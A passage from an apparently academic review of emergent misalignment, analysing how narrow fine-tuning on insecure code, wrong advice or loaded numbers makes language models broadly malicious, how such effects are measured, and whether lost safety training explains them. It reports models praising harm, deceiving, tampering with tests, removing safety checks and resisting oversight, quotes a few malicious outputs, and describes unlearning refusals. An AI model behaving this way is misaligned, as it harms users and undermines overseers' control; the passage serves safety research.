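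Changes in behavior spread more when the domains and tasks were similar, but task similarity had the stronger effect. Changing the task sharply reduced the spread even between similar domains. Across six tasks, changes spread to other domains more when the model had learned the task well before the last training stage than when it had learned it poorly. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so an update in one domain affects the others.

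Pretraining data also mattered on the hardest task, where misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in that data went from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, this misalignment stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the share.

All this fits well with overlapping gradients, because two prompts that require the same computation depend on many of the same weights, whatever their topics. But Askin and colleagues did not measure gradient overlap, so the connection is an inference.

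### Why the spillover is malicious

Gradient overlap, shared tokens and task similarity help explain how far a change spreads, but they are much less useful for explaining what spreads. Awasthi and colleagues' bound gives only a minimum size for the change on other prompts, so a model that started answering every question in Python would satisfy it as well as one that started praising dictators. Models trained on insecure code do sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which Wang and colleagues do not count as misaligned.

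The secure-code control makes the gap clearer. It uses the same requests and programming language, so its gradients probably also overlap with those of unrelated questions, and its effects should spread too. Yet training on it produces no malice. In the artificial language, the answer that spreads is "misaligned" only by label, which shows that similarity of task is enough for a behavior to spread, whether or not it is harmful.

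Wrong training replies do not seem to be enough to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions written by human programmers and on about 5,000 poor human answers to mathematics questions. Once they excluded incoherent checkpoints, misalignment was below 1%. People mostly write bad code and mathematics by mistake, while the synthetic replies were wrong by design. A model may detect that difference. The human data also differ in style and missing context, among other things, so this comparison only suggests that apparent intent matters.

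Training on the same kind of cheating can also cause milder misconduct outside the training task. GPT-4o models trained on 6,000 examples of tampering with software tests scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main misalignment measure, but they became more likely to claim results from tools they could not use and to remove safety checks in pursuit of a goal. The content of the training data seems to influence what kind of misconduct appears as well as how much.

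The clearest sign that associations from pretraining are involved comes from a dataset of number sequences. Quanta Magazine reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on sequences containing figures such as 666 and 1488, which have satanic and neo-Nazi associations. When asked how to make a quick buck, one of these models replied, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate." Unlike a security flaw, a number can't harm a user, and it is linked to wrongdoing only through what people have written about it, which was in the model's pretraining data.

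In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose one way such associations could spread the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A model represents more features than it can keep fully separate, so their directions overlap, and training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbors in proportion to their similarity. If harmful features lie near the feature that insecure code activates, training on insecure code strengthens them too. Wang and colleagues instead emphasize features that represent whole characters. Unlike gradient overlap alone, either proposal can explain which other behaviors change, but both depend on how pretraining arranged the features.

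Broad misalignment may not require weight updates. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that misaligned examples in the prompt can also cause it. The strength of the effect depends on whether the prompt presents the harmful text as behavior for the model to continue. This resembles the educational control, where the same code had a different effect because the request gave it a different meaning. An account based only on gradients can't explain the in-context case, where the model must use what it already knows to infer from a few examples what kind of replies belong in the conversation.

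## How fragility and spread are measured

Studies of refusal and studies of emergent misalignment both report a percentage of bad replies, but these percentages are not directly comparable because the tests behind them differ at almost every step. The table shows the usual form of each test. The right-hand column follows Betley and colleagues' original method, which Domingues and colleagues say most later studies have kept.

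| | Tests of refusal | Tests of emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful requests, such as the 330 in HEx-PHI | Open questions that mostly ask for nothing harmful, either 8 selected ones or a longer list of 48 |
| Bad reply | Gives the harmful help the user asked for | Expresses malice or gives harmful advice that nobody asked for |
| Judge | A language model, or a search for stock refusal phrases | A language model that scores alignment and coherence separately |
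| Threshold | Often a yes-or-no verdict, sometimes a scale from 1 to 5 | Alignment below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Coherence filter | Often none | Only replies with a coherence score above 50 count |
| Sampling | Many requests, often with one reply each | Few questions, with many random replies to each |
| Reference model | The same model before the new fine-tuning | The original model, and often one fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind |

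The coherence filter removes gibberish from the denominator of the misalignment rate. If a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 500 are gibberish and another 100 are misaligned, its misalignment rate is 20% with the filter and 10% without it.

### Why 80% and 20% are not comparable

One hypothetical model does whatever users ask but has no harmful tendencies of its own. Another still refuses harmful requests but sometimes gives malicious answers to innocent questions.

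| Invented model | Harmful-compliance rate | Misalignment rate on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 80% | 0% |
| Malicious | 2% | 20% |

The obedient model's 80% is measured on harmful requests and the malicious model's 20% on open questions, so neither percentage can be converted into the other, and the higher one does not make the obedient model four times as misaligned. Which model does more harm depends on what people ask. If half of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests and half are open questions, the obedient model gives 400 bad replies and the malicious one gives 110. If only one of the 1,000 is a harmful request and the rest are open questions, the obedient model gives about one and the malicious one about 200.

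In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) created a real counterpart to the malicious model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, then gave it both kinds of test. Measuring only refusals would have revealed almost nothing wrong, since the model refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 99.0% for both the original model and a version trained on secure code. But 7.5% of its answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code version.

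### One model, many rates

The size of the effect varied widely across other tests of the same GPT-4o model. Its accuracy was 23.1 percentage points lower than the secure-code version's on a deception benchmark and 19.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions because they produced interesting behavior. The model's average alignment score was about 30 points lower than the secure-code version's on each of the questions about its wish and what it would do as ruler of the world, but less than 3 points lower on each of those about boredom and a tiresome husband. The wish and ruler questions account for about 60% of the total gap over all eight. Across the longer list of 48 questions, the average gap was only 6.5 points.

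A misalignment rate also combines how often a model misbehaves with how many kinds of prompt are affected. A model that always answers one of the eight questions badly and the other seven well has a rate of 12.5%. So does a model that answers each of them badly one time in eight, although its misbehavior is much broader.

The same questions can give different rates. Schreiber and Goldstein found a rate of 7.5%, well below the 20% in the original study, although both groups trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Differences in the training runs or the judging could explain the gap. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which the rate shifted substantially when different judges scored identical replies.

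The format of the test also affects how misaligned a model appears. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images, on harmful data from a narrow domain. One version had a misalignment score of 70.7 on tests that combined images and text, and 41.2 on text-only tests.

### Insecure code in twelve open models

To find out how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code. The models came from four families and had 4 to 671 billion parameters. Across all training runs and saved checkpoints, they evaluated more than a million replies.

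Their main test has 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. Unfinished sentences suit base models as well as assistants, because both can continue a text.

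Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code version, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. They trained almost every model twice with different random seeds and called the effect consistent if it was significant both times.

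Only two of the 12 models met that standard. Three more showed a significant effect in one run. The table gives the difference in average score for these five, with an asterisk for significant results.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
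| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

This is good evidence that insecure code does not reliably cause broad misalignment in open models, but a non-significant result does not show that there was no effect. The first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed a larger difference than either run of Qwen3-235B, but its scores evidently varied too much for the test to rule out chance. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance in its first run, with a probability of 5.1%. If that probability had been just under the limit, the main result would have been three models out of 12.

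The effect was stronger in larger models. The correlation between parameter count and misalignment was 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few very large models drive this result and that differences between model families could explain it.

The figure of two in 12 also applies only to insecure code. Training the same 12 models on reckless medical advice made all of them significantly misaligned on the unfinished sentences. But many of these sentences concern safety and harm, so for the medical models they are less clearly a test of unrelated behavior.

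### What "late in training" means

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during the roughly 40 steps of training. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code and secure-code versions did not differ significantly. By then, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs, as measured on held-out examples. They conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

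"Late" here means late relative to learning the task. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed the strongest effect, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8, a fifth of the way through training. By then the model had learned 93.3% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. In the remaining runs, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 12 and 36.

With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after an average of 38.6% of the total improvement in training loss. No model could reach 90% of that improvement without becoming misaligned. The 38.6% and the 93% measure progress in different ways, so the size of the gap between them means little. But the medical results show that models don't always learn the narrow task before becoming misaligned.

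### Whether early stopping removes the effect

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned its task, developers could prevent it by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend this, but the benefit is hard to judge because they count a checkpoint as safe whenever the difference between the two versions is not significant. Among the finished models, one difference of 1.34 points on a 10-point scale was not significant, so a "safe" checkpoint could still be noticeably misaligned. This is less of a concern for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference stayed near zero until step 8 in the run they plotted and then rose sharply.

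They also tested two models for hidden misalignment with system prompts meant to bring it out, including some that told the model to be evil or malicious. The table gives the share of completions that scored 3 or less out of 10.

| Model and system prompt | Secure code | Insecure code, stopped early | Insecure code, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

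In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped version behaved much more like the secure-code version than the fully trained one. On prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code, the secure-code version gave misaligned completions more often (60–64%) than the early-stopped one (36–45%). In Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped version behaved almost like the fully trained one. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that early stopping prevented misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B.

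The Qwen result resembles the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found in models that had passed the standard questions. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret because 22% of completions from the control, the secure-code version, were misaligned even at baseline. A small amount of hidden misalignment would be hard to detect against that rate.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead used a learning rate of 3% of the default. This shrank the alignment gap by about three quarters, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-coding task.

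### Different behavior behind the same rate

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure which behaviors change and by how much. It has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each of eight behaviors: toxic content, hostility to human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false factual claims and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models.

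For 12 of the 13 datasets, the matched controls were models trained on the same prompts with good replies instead of bad ones. The control for the thirteenth dataset, insecure code, was trained on secure code with mostly different prompts.

EMERGE compares how often a model shows a behavior before and after fine-tuning. If these rates are r and r′, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model has used up. A rise from 5% to 25% gives a shift of 0.21, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.50. This can make a modest change look large when a behavior was already common. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive replies about 70% of the time before fine-tuning. An average rise of 12 percentage points produced a shift of 0.425.

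Across all models and behaviors, the average shift was 0.233 after training on the misaligned data and −0.023 in the controls. Since most controls used the same prompts as the misaligned data, the bad replies must have caused most of the difference. The one clear exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, so part of its apparent misalignment from insecure code may come from training on code in general.

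Average shifts ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model resists spillover, because the model may have learned too little of the narrow behavior for anything to spread. Qwen3.8-27B may be such a case. Two of the datasets directly trained false claims and sycophancy, which EMERGE also measures, yet this model showed almost no increase in either on subjects absent from the training data. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this happened because their LoRA setup left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged.

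They then gave all 104 models the eight original questions. The resulting rates tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly predicted which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, about four times what chance variation in the test items would produce.

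Some changes did not show up in the eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, the rate on these questions was zero after training on either insecure code or one set of wrong mathematics answers. Yet the insecure code produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and the mathematics answers produced a shift of 0.31 in deception. Training on incorrect financial advice gave a higher rate on the eight questions than training on sycophantic replies (18% against 17%), although its average shift was less than half as large.

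EMERGE also mixes the two kinds of tests that the standard protocols keep separate. Many of its items on weapons, dangerous content and toxic content are harmful requests, so an obedient model with no malice would do badly on them. The deception items pressure the model to deny a fact, and an obedient model might do that too. The discrimination results are harder to explain by obedience. Those items describe an ambiguous situation and ask which person did something, and a model fails if it guesses from a stereotype instead of answering that the text doesn't give enough information. The average shift on these items was 0.236, compared with −0.007 in the controls.

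The judging is another weak point. Two language models scored every reply, and they agreed well with each other, with an average kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But their agreement with a human annotator averaged only about 0.60, and for deception it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The human comparison used only about 22 replies per behavior. Deception accounted for 63% of the largest differences between models with identical rates, so the evidence for hidden differences in behavior depends heavily on one of the least reliable scores.

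### Misconduct inside the training subject

Some misaligned replies on a general test may come from the training subject itself. If a model trained on insecure code writes malware when asked, it is doing something close to what it learned. Counting that reply as evidence of a new aim makes the change look broader than it is. The same is true when a model answers a serious question in a lurid style it learned from fiction, or gives dangerous electrical advice because fine-tuning damaged its knowledge.

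Domingues and colleagues reduce the problem by assigning each test item to one of 15 subjects and removing items that match the training data. This removed only 1.6% of the items for insecure code, but nearly half for broad datasets such as the one made of sycophantic replies. They did not report the shifts without this filter, so the amount of inflation in earlier studies remains unknown.

The filter also applies only to the prompt, although their definition of emergent misalignment requires the harmful content to fall outside the training subject too. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice tells a bored user to take a dangerous dose of a sedative. The question about boredom passes the filter, but the reply is bad medical advice. An answer that praised a dictator would be much better evidence that the misalignment had spread beyond medicine. Distinguishing the two kinds of answer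 requires a judge that is given the training subject and checks the reply as well as the question.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest how much overlap can matter. Medical training lowered alignment scores in all 12 models, but it made only seven significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA. If they had tested the models only on unfinished sentences, the change would have seemed nearly universal.

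### How much of the conflict remains

Better measurement considerably weakens one version of the finding that narrow fine-tuning generalizes broadly. Insecure code is the best-known cause of emergent misalignment, but it has little consistent effect in open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found no model in that range that was misaligned in both runs, and Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight original questions. Treating the GPT-4o result as typical of language models therefore overestimates how broad the effect usually is.

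Other training data have clearer effects. The shifts that EMERGE found remained after the researchers removed test items on the training subject and compared most models with controls trained on the same prompts. Loss of general ability explains little of these shifts. On the four behaviors where a model might fail just by getting the answer wrong, the average shift was 0.261 after misaligned training and −0.023 in the controls, although the two groups' changes in capability test scores differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

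Different measurements therefore explain why the two literatures report different percentages, as well as some of the claimed breadth. They cannot explain why GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, still refused nearly all harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Both results come from the same model, so the explanation must involve what the fine-tuning changed.

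## Whether broad misalignment is only lost safety training

The simplest explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a thin layer of safety training, and the model returns to behavior it learned in pretraining. Giordani calls the result "re-emergent" misalignment because, on this account, the behavior is not new.

This erosion account would resolve the apparent contradiction because it holds that narrow fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. The fine-tuning would undo safety training that was itself a small update, and the resulting misalignment would be broad because the base model's habits extend to every subject. Ji and colleagues' elasticity, a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretrained behavior, could explain why so little training is enough. If the account is right, trained values thinly cover dispositions that safety training never altered,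 and weakening those values on one subject exposes the dispositions on all subjects.

If broad misalignment is only lost safety training, a misaligned model should resemble its base model. It should also lose its refusals, the most visible product of safety training. Narrow fine-tuning should not make a model much more misaligned if it never had safety training.

### The resemblance to the base model

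Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant made from it, and a copy of the assistant fine-tuned on insecure code. In the original study, a model had described a wish to kill humans who are dangerous to it. Giordani measured the probability that each version gave to this harmful answer. The assistant gave it a much lower probability than the other two, which gave it similar probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant favored continuations such as "help" and "provide". The base model and the misaligned copy spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

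These figures come from a single question and answer, although Giordani reports the same pattern across datasets. Two models can also give a sentence the same probability for different reasons. Suppose a base model imitates many kinds of speaker, 1% of them malicious, and a fine-tuned assistant has learned to be malicious 1% of the time. Both would give malicious answers equally often, even though the assistant has not gone back to imitating many kinds of speaker.

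Giordani next looked at what the assistant would learn from two datasets of identical insecure code, only one of which states an educational purpose. He compared the losses on each token and the gradients for one set of weights in the last layer. These were similar for examples from the same dataset but unrelated or opposed for examples from different datasets. He concludes that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code, and that training on the insecure-code data works against its alignment.

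The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Giordani subtracted an average from the vectors before comparing them, which can make two groups look opposed when they only differ. If one group of numbers averages 10 and the other 12, subtracting the overall average of 11 leaves averages of −1 and +1. He must have subtracted a common average, because subtracting each dataset's own average would have removed the similarity within it. A more direct test of erosion would check whether the insecure-code gradients push the assistant's weights back toward the base model's.

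Giordani considers the models' activations his strongest evidence. At each layer, he subtracted the base model's average activations from the assistant's, using the first 64 tokens of the insecure-code replies, and called the result the alignment direction. He then measured each model's position along it. The misaligned model stayed close to the assistant in the early layers and moved toward the base model in the deeper ones.

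Measuring position along one direction misses movement in every other direction. Suppose the base model's activations are at (0, 0), the assistant's at (1, 0) and the misaligned model's at (0.6, 3), where the first coordinate is position along the alignment direction. By this measure the misaligned model has moved 40% of the way back to the base model, but most of its movement is along the second coordinate. The alignment direction also includes everything else that assistant training changed in how the model processes code, such as its conversational style. And because none of the three models was fine-tuned on secure code, any further training on code could cause the same drift.

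Giordani also asked whether assistant training changes a model in similar ways on insecure code and on toxic conversation. For each dataset, he found the main directions in which the assistant's activations differed from the base model's. The leading direction for toxic replies closely matched the second direction for insecure code. This supports the idea that good behavior on different subjects depends on shared structure, which would explain how damage on one subject could spread to others. But he did not include the misaligned model in this comparison, so the result does not show that fine-tuning weakened the shared structure.

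Schreiber and Goldstein offer indirect support from a larger set of models. The more aligned a model was at the start, the more its alignment fell during training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that held after they controlled for model size. They consider this consistent with erosion but acknowledge that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The correlation could also arise from any process that brings different models to a similar level, since a model that drops from 9 to 5 on a 10-point scale falls four times as far as one that drops from 6 to 5.

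### Unlearning refusals on one subject

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, came close to producing erosion directly. They collected a model's refusals of requests on one subject, then made it less likely to produce them through machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. The data contained no harmful answers for the model to imitate.

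For a request x and a refusal r, the method minimizes

−(2/β) log σ(−β log R), where R = π(r | x) / π_aligned(r | x).

Here β is a constant, and R is the refusal's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. Each step lowers log π(r | x) with a strength proportional to 2Rᵝ / (1 + Rᵝ). This factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the refusal becomes improbable, at which point training largely stops.

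Mushtaq and colleagues applied the method to 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen assistants, once for cybersecurity and once for a category they called safety, drawn from several benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for five of the seven subjects they tested.

| Subject of request | Mistral, before | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned | Qwen, before | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned |
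|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% | 98% | 91% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

Unlearning safety refusals removed nearly as many cybersecurity refusals as unlearning them directly. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a much smaller effect on other subjects, apart from a 30-point drop on safety in Mistral. In that model, the effect on other subjects roughly followed how similar the subjects' representations were in an early layer before unlearning. General ability hardly changed, since the researchers kept only checkpoints that had lost less than three points on a sample of MMLU.

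Adding refusals from the other subjects to the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. After safety unlearning with this addition, Mistral refused 69.5% of the cybersecurity requests, slightly more than it had originally, but only 56.5% of those about bias.

The study is good evidence that a loss of refusals can spread from one subject to others. Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals and did not ask the open questions that can reveal malice. In Qwen, unlearning safety refusals also lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%. The model apparently became less likely to refuse requests in general, which makes it more obedient but not necessarily malicious.

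### Jailbroken models are not malicious

If safety training hides malice in the base model, removing refusals should expose it. Betley and colleagues tested this in their original study by comparing the insecure-code models with "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. According to yongzx's blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of the jailbroken models' training examples were harmless and 2% showed the assistant complying with a harmful request.

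In his talk, Evans says that the jailbroken models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight open questions, while the insecure-code models gave such answers but still refused most harmful requests. He reports that only the insecure-code models were clearly misaligned across several other tests, including TruthfulQA and Machiavelli, a set of text-based games that measures whether models act unethically to gain rewards.

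The erosion account is hard to reconcile with either half of this result. The jailbroken models lost much of the refusal behavior they had learned in safety training but showed no malice, while the insecure-code models became malicious even though they kept most of their refusals.

The evidence from the jailbroken models is weaker than it looks, because 98% of their training data was harmless replies. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data mostly confined misalignment to prompts that resembled the insecure code. The harmless replies may have kept misalignment out of the jailbroken models' everyday behavior in a similar way. A model trained only on replies that comply with harmful requests would be a fairer comparison.

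This problem does not affect the second half. A defender of the view that broad misalignment is only lost safety training could answer that refusals are more durable than the rest of that training, so fine-tuning on insecure code removes the rest first. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly Llama-2 lost its refusals when fine-tuned on harmless data, though GPT-4o is a much larger model and its refusals may be more durable.

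### Models without safety training

Wang and colleagues tested the account more directly by repeating their experiments on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed safety-related questions and refusals from this model's post-training data, then trained it to answer every request.

Before any narrow fine-tuning, 7% of the helpful-only model's answers counted as misaligned, but the misalignment did not extend across the test questions in general. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues suspect that the behavior spread from the helpful-only training, which had included requests for cruel insults and for self-harm instructions.

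The 7% gives a rough idea of how much misalignment the loss of safety training could cause. If GPT-4o lost all its safety training and nothing else changed, it should behave much like the helpful-only model, with occasional failures in a few areas. If this loss fully explained broad misalignment, further fine-tuning should not make the helpful-only model broadly malicious, because that model has no safety training to lose.

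Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code made a helpful-only model about as misaligned as a safety-trained one, with a nearly identical pattern of misbehavior. Safety training therefore made little difference in either direction, and losing it cannot be necessary for broad misalignment.

With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, so safety training seems to have limited the effect. This difference is consistent with erosion, since a model that has lost part of its safety training should still behave better than one that never had any. But erosion does not easily explain why the helpful-only model got worse at all. The evidence is slightly weaker than in the GPT-4o experiment, because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests on some subjects and so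 had some refusal behavior left to lose.

Other data had an effect on helpful-only GPT-4o that looks more like erosion. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless answers written by people, or on examples of cheating on software tests, its misalignment rate rose to as much as three times the original 7%. But the misaligned answers were mostly of the kinds it had given before. Fine-tuning can thus amplify an existing fault without adding new ones, which on these measurements looks quite different from the effect of fine-tuning on wrong advice. Wang and colleagues did not investigate this amplification further and do not know whether it occurs in other models.

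### Pruning before the fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues used pruning to find the weights that support harmful replies, then used the same method to look for weights that support emergent misalignment. They first fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice, and scored each weight by how much it contributed to the resulting replies. They then took the original assistant, pruned the highest-scoring weights except those important for ordinary abilities, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the harmful advice.

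Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all the models for all three kinds of advice. Orgad and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned only if it fell outside the training subject. The models still learned to give the bad advice. In most cases, pruning weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

Pruning randomly chosen weights did not have this effect, and neither did pruning the weights that support harmful replies. The second result bears directly on erosion, because if broad misalignment were the model's ordinary ability to write harmful replies, released when refusal weakens, disabling that ability should reduce it. Orgad and colleagues had earlier shown that pruning these weights impairs harmful replies, even in models that cannot refuse. Broad misalignment and harmful replies evidently depend on different weights, at least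 in part.

The result does not rule out that narrow fine-tuning weakens assistant training more broadly, beyond safety training. The weights that matter for emergent misalignment were already in the assistant before the narrow fine-tuning, so they might support pretrained tendencies that assistant training normally suppresses. Pruning would then work by removing those tendencies. Orgad and colleagues say that their method identifies weights a behavior needs but not the whole mechanism, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning released a suppressed behavior or built a new one from existing parts.

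### What a defender can still say

Developers of a helpful-only model remove its refusals, but they still train it to be polite, answer the question and take the user's side. Narrow fine-tuning might erode this general character even when there is no safety training to erode. Insecure-code models could then keep their refusals and still act against their users, because post-training would have produced the refusals and the general character separately. This explanation would also fit the pruning results.

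This reply keeps the claim that fine-tuning erodes earlier training but changes which training is eroded, so the account no longer explains emergent misalignment by how shallow safety training is. The revised account predicts that the effect will be absent, or at least much weaker, in models with no assistant training of any kind.

Base models are the natural test, but published evidence on them is limited. Evans reports that base models fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, and more so than assistants tested the same way. The researchers had to format their questions like the coding prompts, because the base models otherwise answered everything with code. The difference between insecure-code and secure-code training also appeared earlier in base models than in assistants, though Evans does not know how robust this is.

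Schreiber and Goldstein's results are more mixed. Two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, were each significantly misaligned in one of two runs. In the affected DeepSeek run, the model also became less truthful almost as soon as it began to write insecure code. It had learned only 5.9% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before its TruthfulQA score fell significantly, and the two changes had a correlation of 0.89 over the run. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that in such cases a model learns something general, such as being deceptive, and that the insecure code follows from it. In the other DeepSeek run, truthfulness did not fall until after the model had learned the whole task.

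Some of an assistant's apparent character may be present before post-training begins. The Qwen2.5 base models that Orgad and colleagues tested, for instance, already refuse fairly often. Someone who attributes broad misalignment to lost safety training could object that today's base models have already had some assistant training. But if the character comes from pretraining, losing it is not a return to pretrained behavior, and shallow safety training does not explain the loss.

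Lost post-training may still account for part of the effect. Averaged over both runs, the gap between training on insecure code and training on secure code was 3.74 points in the DeepSeek-V3.1 assistant and 1.82 points in its base model. The extra 1.92 points could come from lost post-training, though the assistant may also have started with a higher score and had further to fall. The Qwen3-30B results are evidence against this role for lost post-training, since the effect was significant in one run of the base model and in neither run of the assistant.

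## Whether a few internal directions explain both results

On the shared-directions account, a behavior such as refusal or malice depends on a few dimensions of the model's activations, out of several thousand. Such a behavior is easy to change because an update only has to move the activations along those dimensions, and the change then affects every prompt whose reply depends on them. The fragility of safety training and the breadth of emergent misalignment would therefore have the same cause, and fine-tuning would not have to undo anything to produce either.

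### A toy model of a shared direction

Let h(x) be the activations that a model computes at some layer for a prompt x. Suppose that the model's tendency toward malice is a score

s(x) = w · h(x),

where w is a fixed vector through which later layers read the behavior. Fine-tuning adds the same vector bv to the activations for every prompt, where v is a direction and b is the size of the step. The new score is

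w · (h(x) + bv) = s(x) + b(w · v).

The added term does not contain x, so every score rises by the same amount. With w = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and b = 5, the rise is 4, whether the prompt asks for a Python function or for something to do when bored. The change also involves few numbers compared with the size of the model. If each activation vector has 5,000 entries, so does bv, while the model has billions of weights.

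To confine the change to coding, the model needs a gate g(x) that equals 1 on coding prompts and 0 elsewhere, so that the score rises by b g(x)(w · v). But every prompt in the narrow training data is about coding, so the gate equals 1 on all of them and the gated and ungated updates fit the data equally well. Learning the gate would require further weight changes that don't reduce the training loss.

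The same rise in score can increase the rate of misaligned replies by different amounts for different prompts. Suppose the probability of a misaligned reply is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the prompt's score, and fine-tuning raises every score by 3. A prompt that starts at −2 goes from 12% to 73%, while one that starts at −6 goes from 0.2% to 5%. Emergent misalignment could therefore be uneven partly because some prompts were already more likely to get a misaligned reply before fine-tuning.

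This probably does not explain all of it. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse replies after fine-tuning, but this correlation was almost absent beforehand, averaging −0.07. However, the original models' scores may all have been close to zero, which would hide differences in how near each prompt was to a bad reply.

### A built-in gate

The toy model becomes more realistic if fine-tuning changes weights instead of adding a fixed vector. Let z(x) be the input to one weight matrix W, so that h(x) = Wz(x). If each training example pushes the score upward equally hard, one step of gradient descent raises the score on any prompt by

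c (z̄ · z(x)),

where z̄ is the average input over the training prompts and c is a constant. The activations still move in a single direction, but how far they move depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. If c is 4 and the similarity z̄ · z(x) is 1 for a coding prompt, 0.7 for an open question and 0.1 for a request to translate a sentence, the scores rise by 4, 2.8 and 0.4.

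This is the overlapping-gradients argument applied to a single layer. It predicts the kind of pattern Li and colleagues found, since they measured how similar each prompt's activations were to the average for the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the replies were afterward, accounting for 22% to 52% of the variation between prompts.

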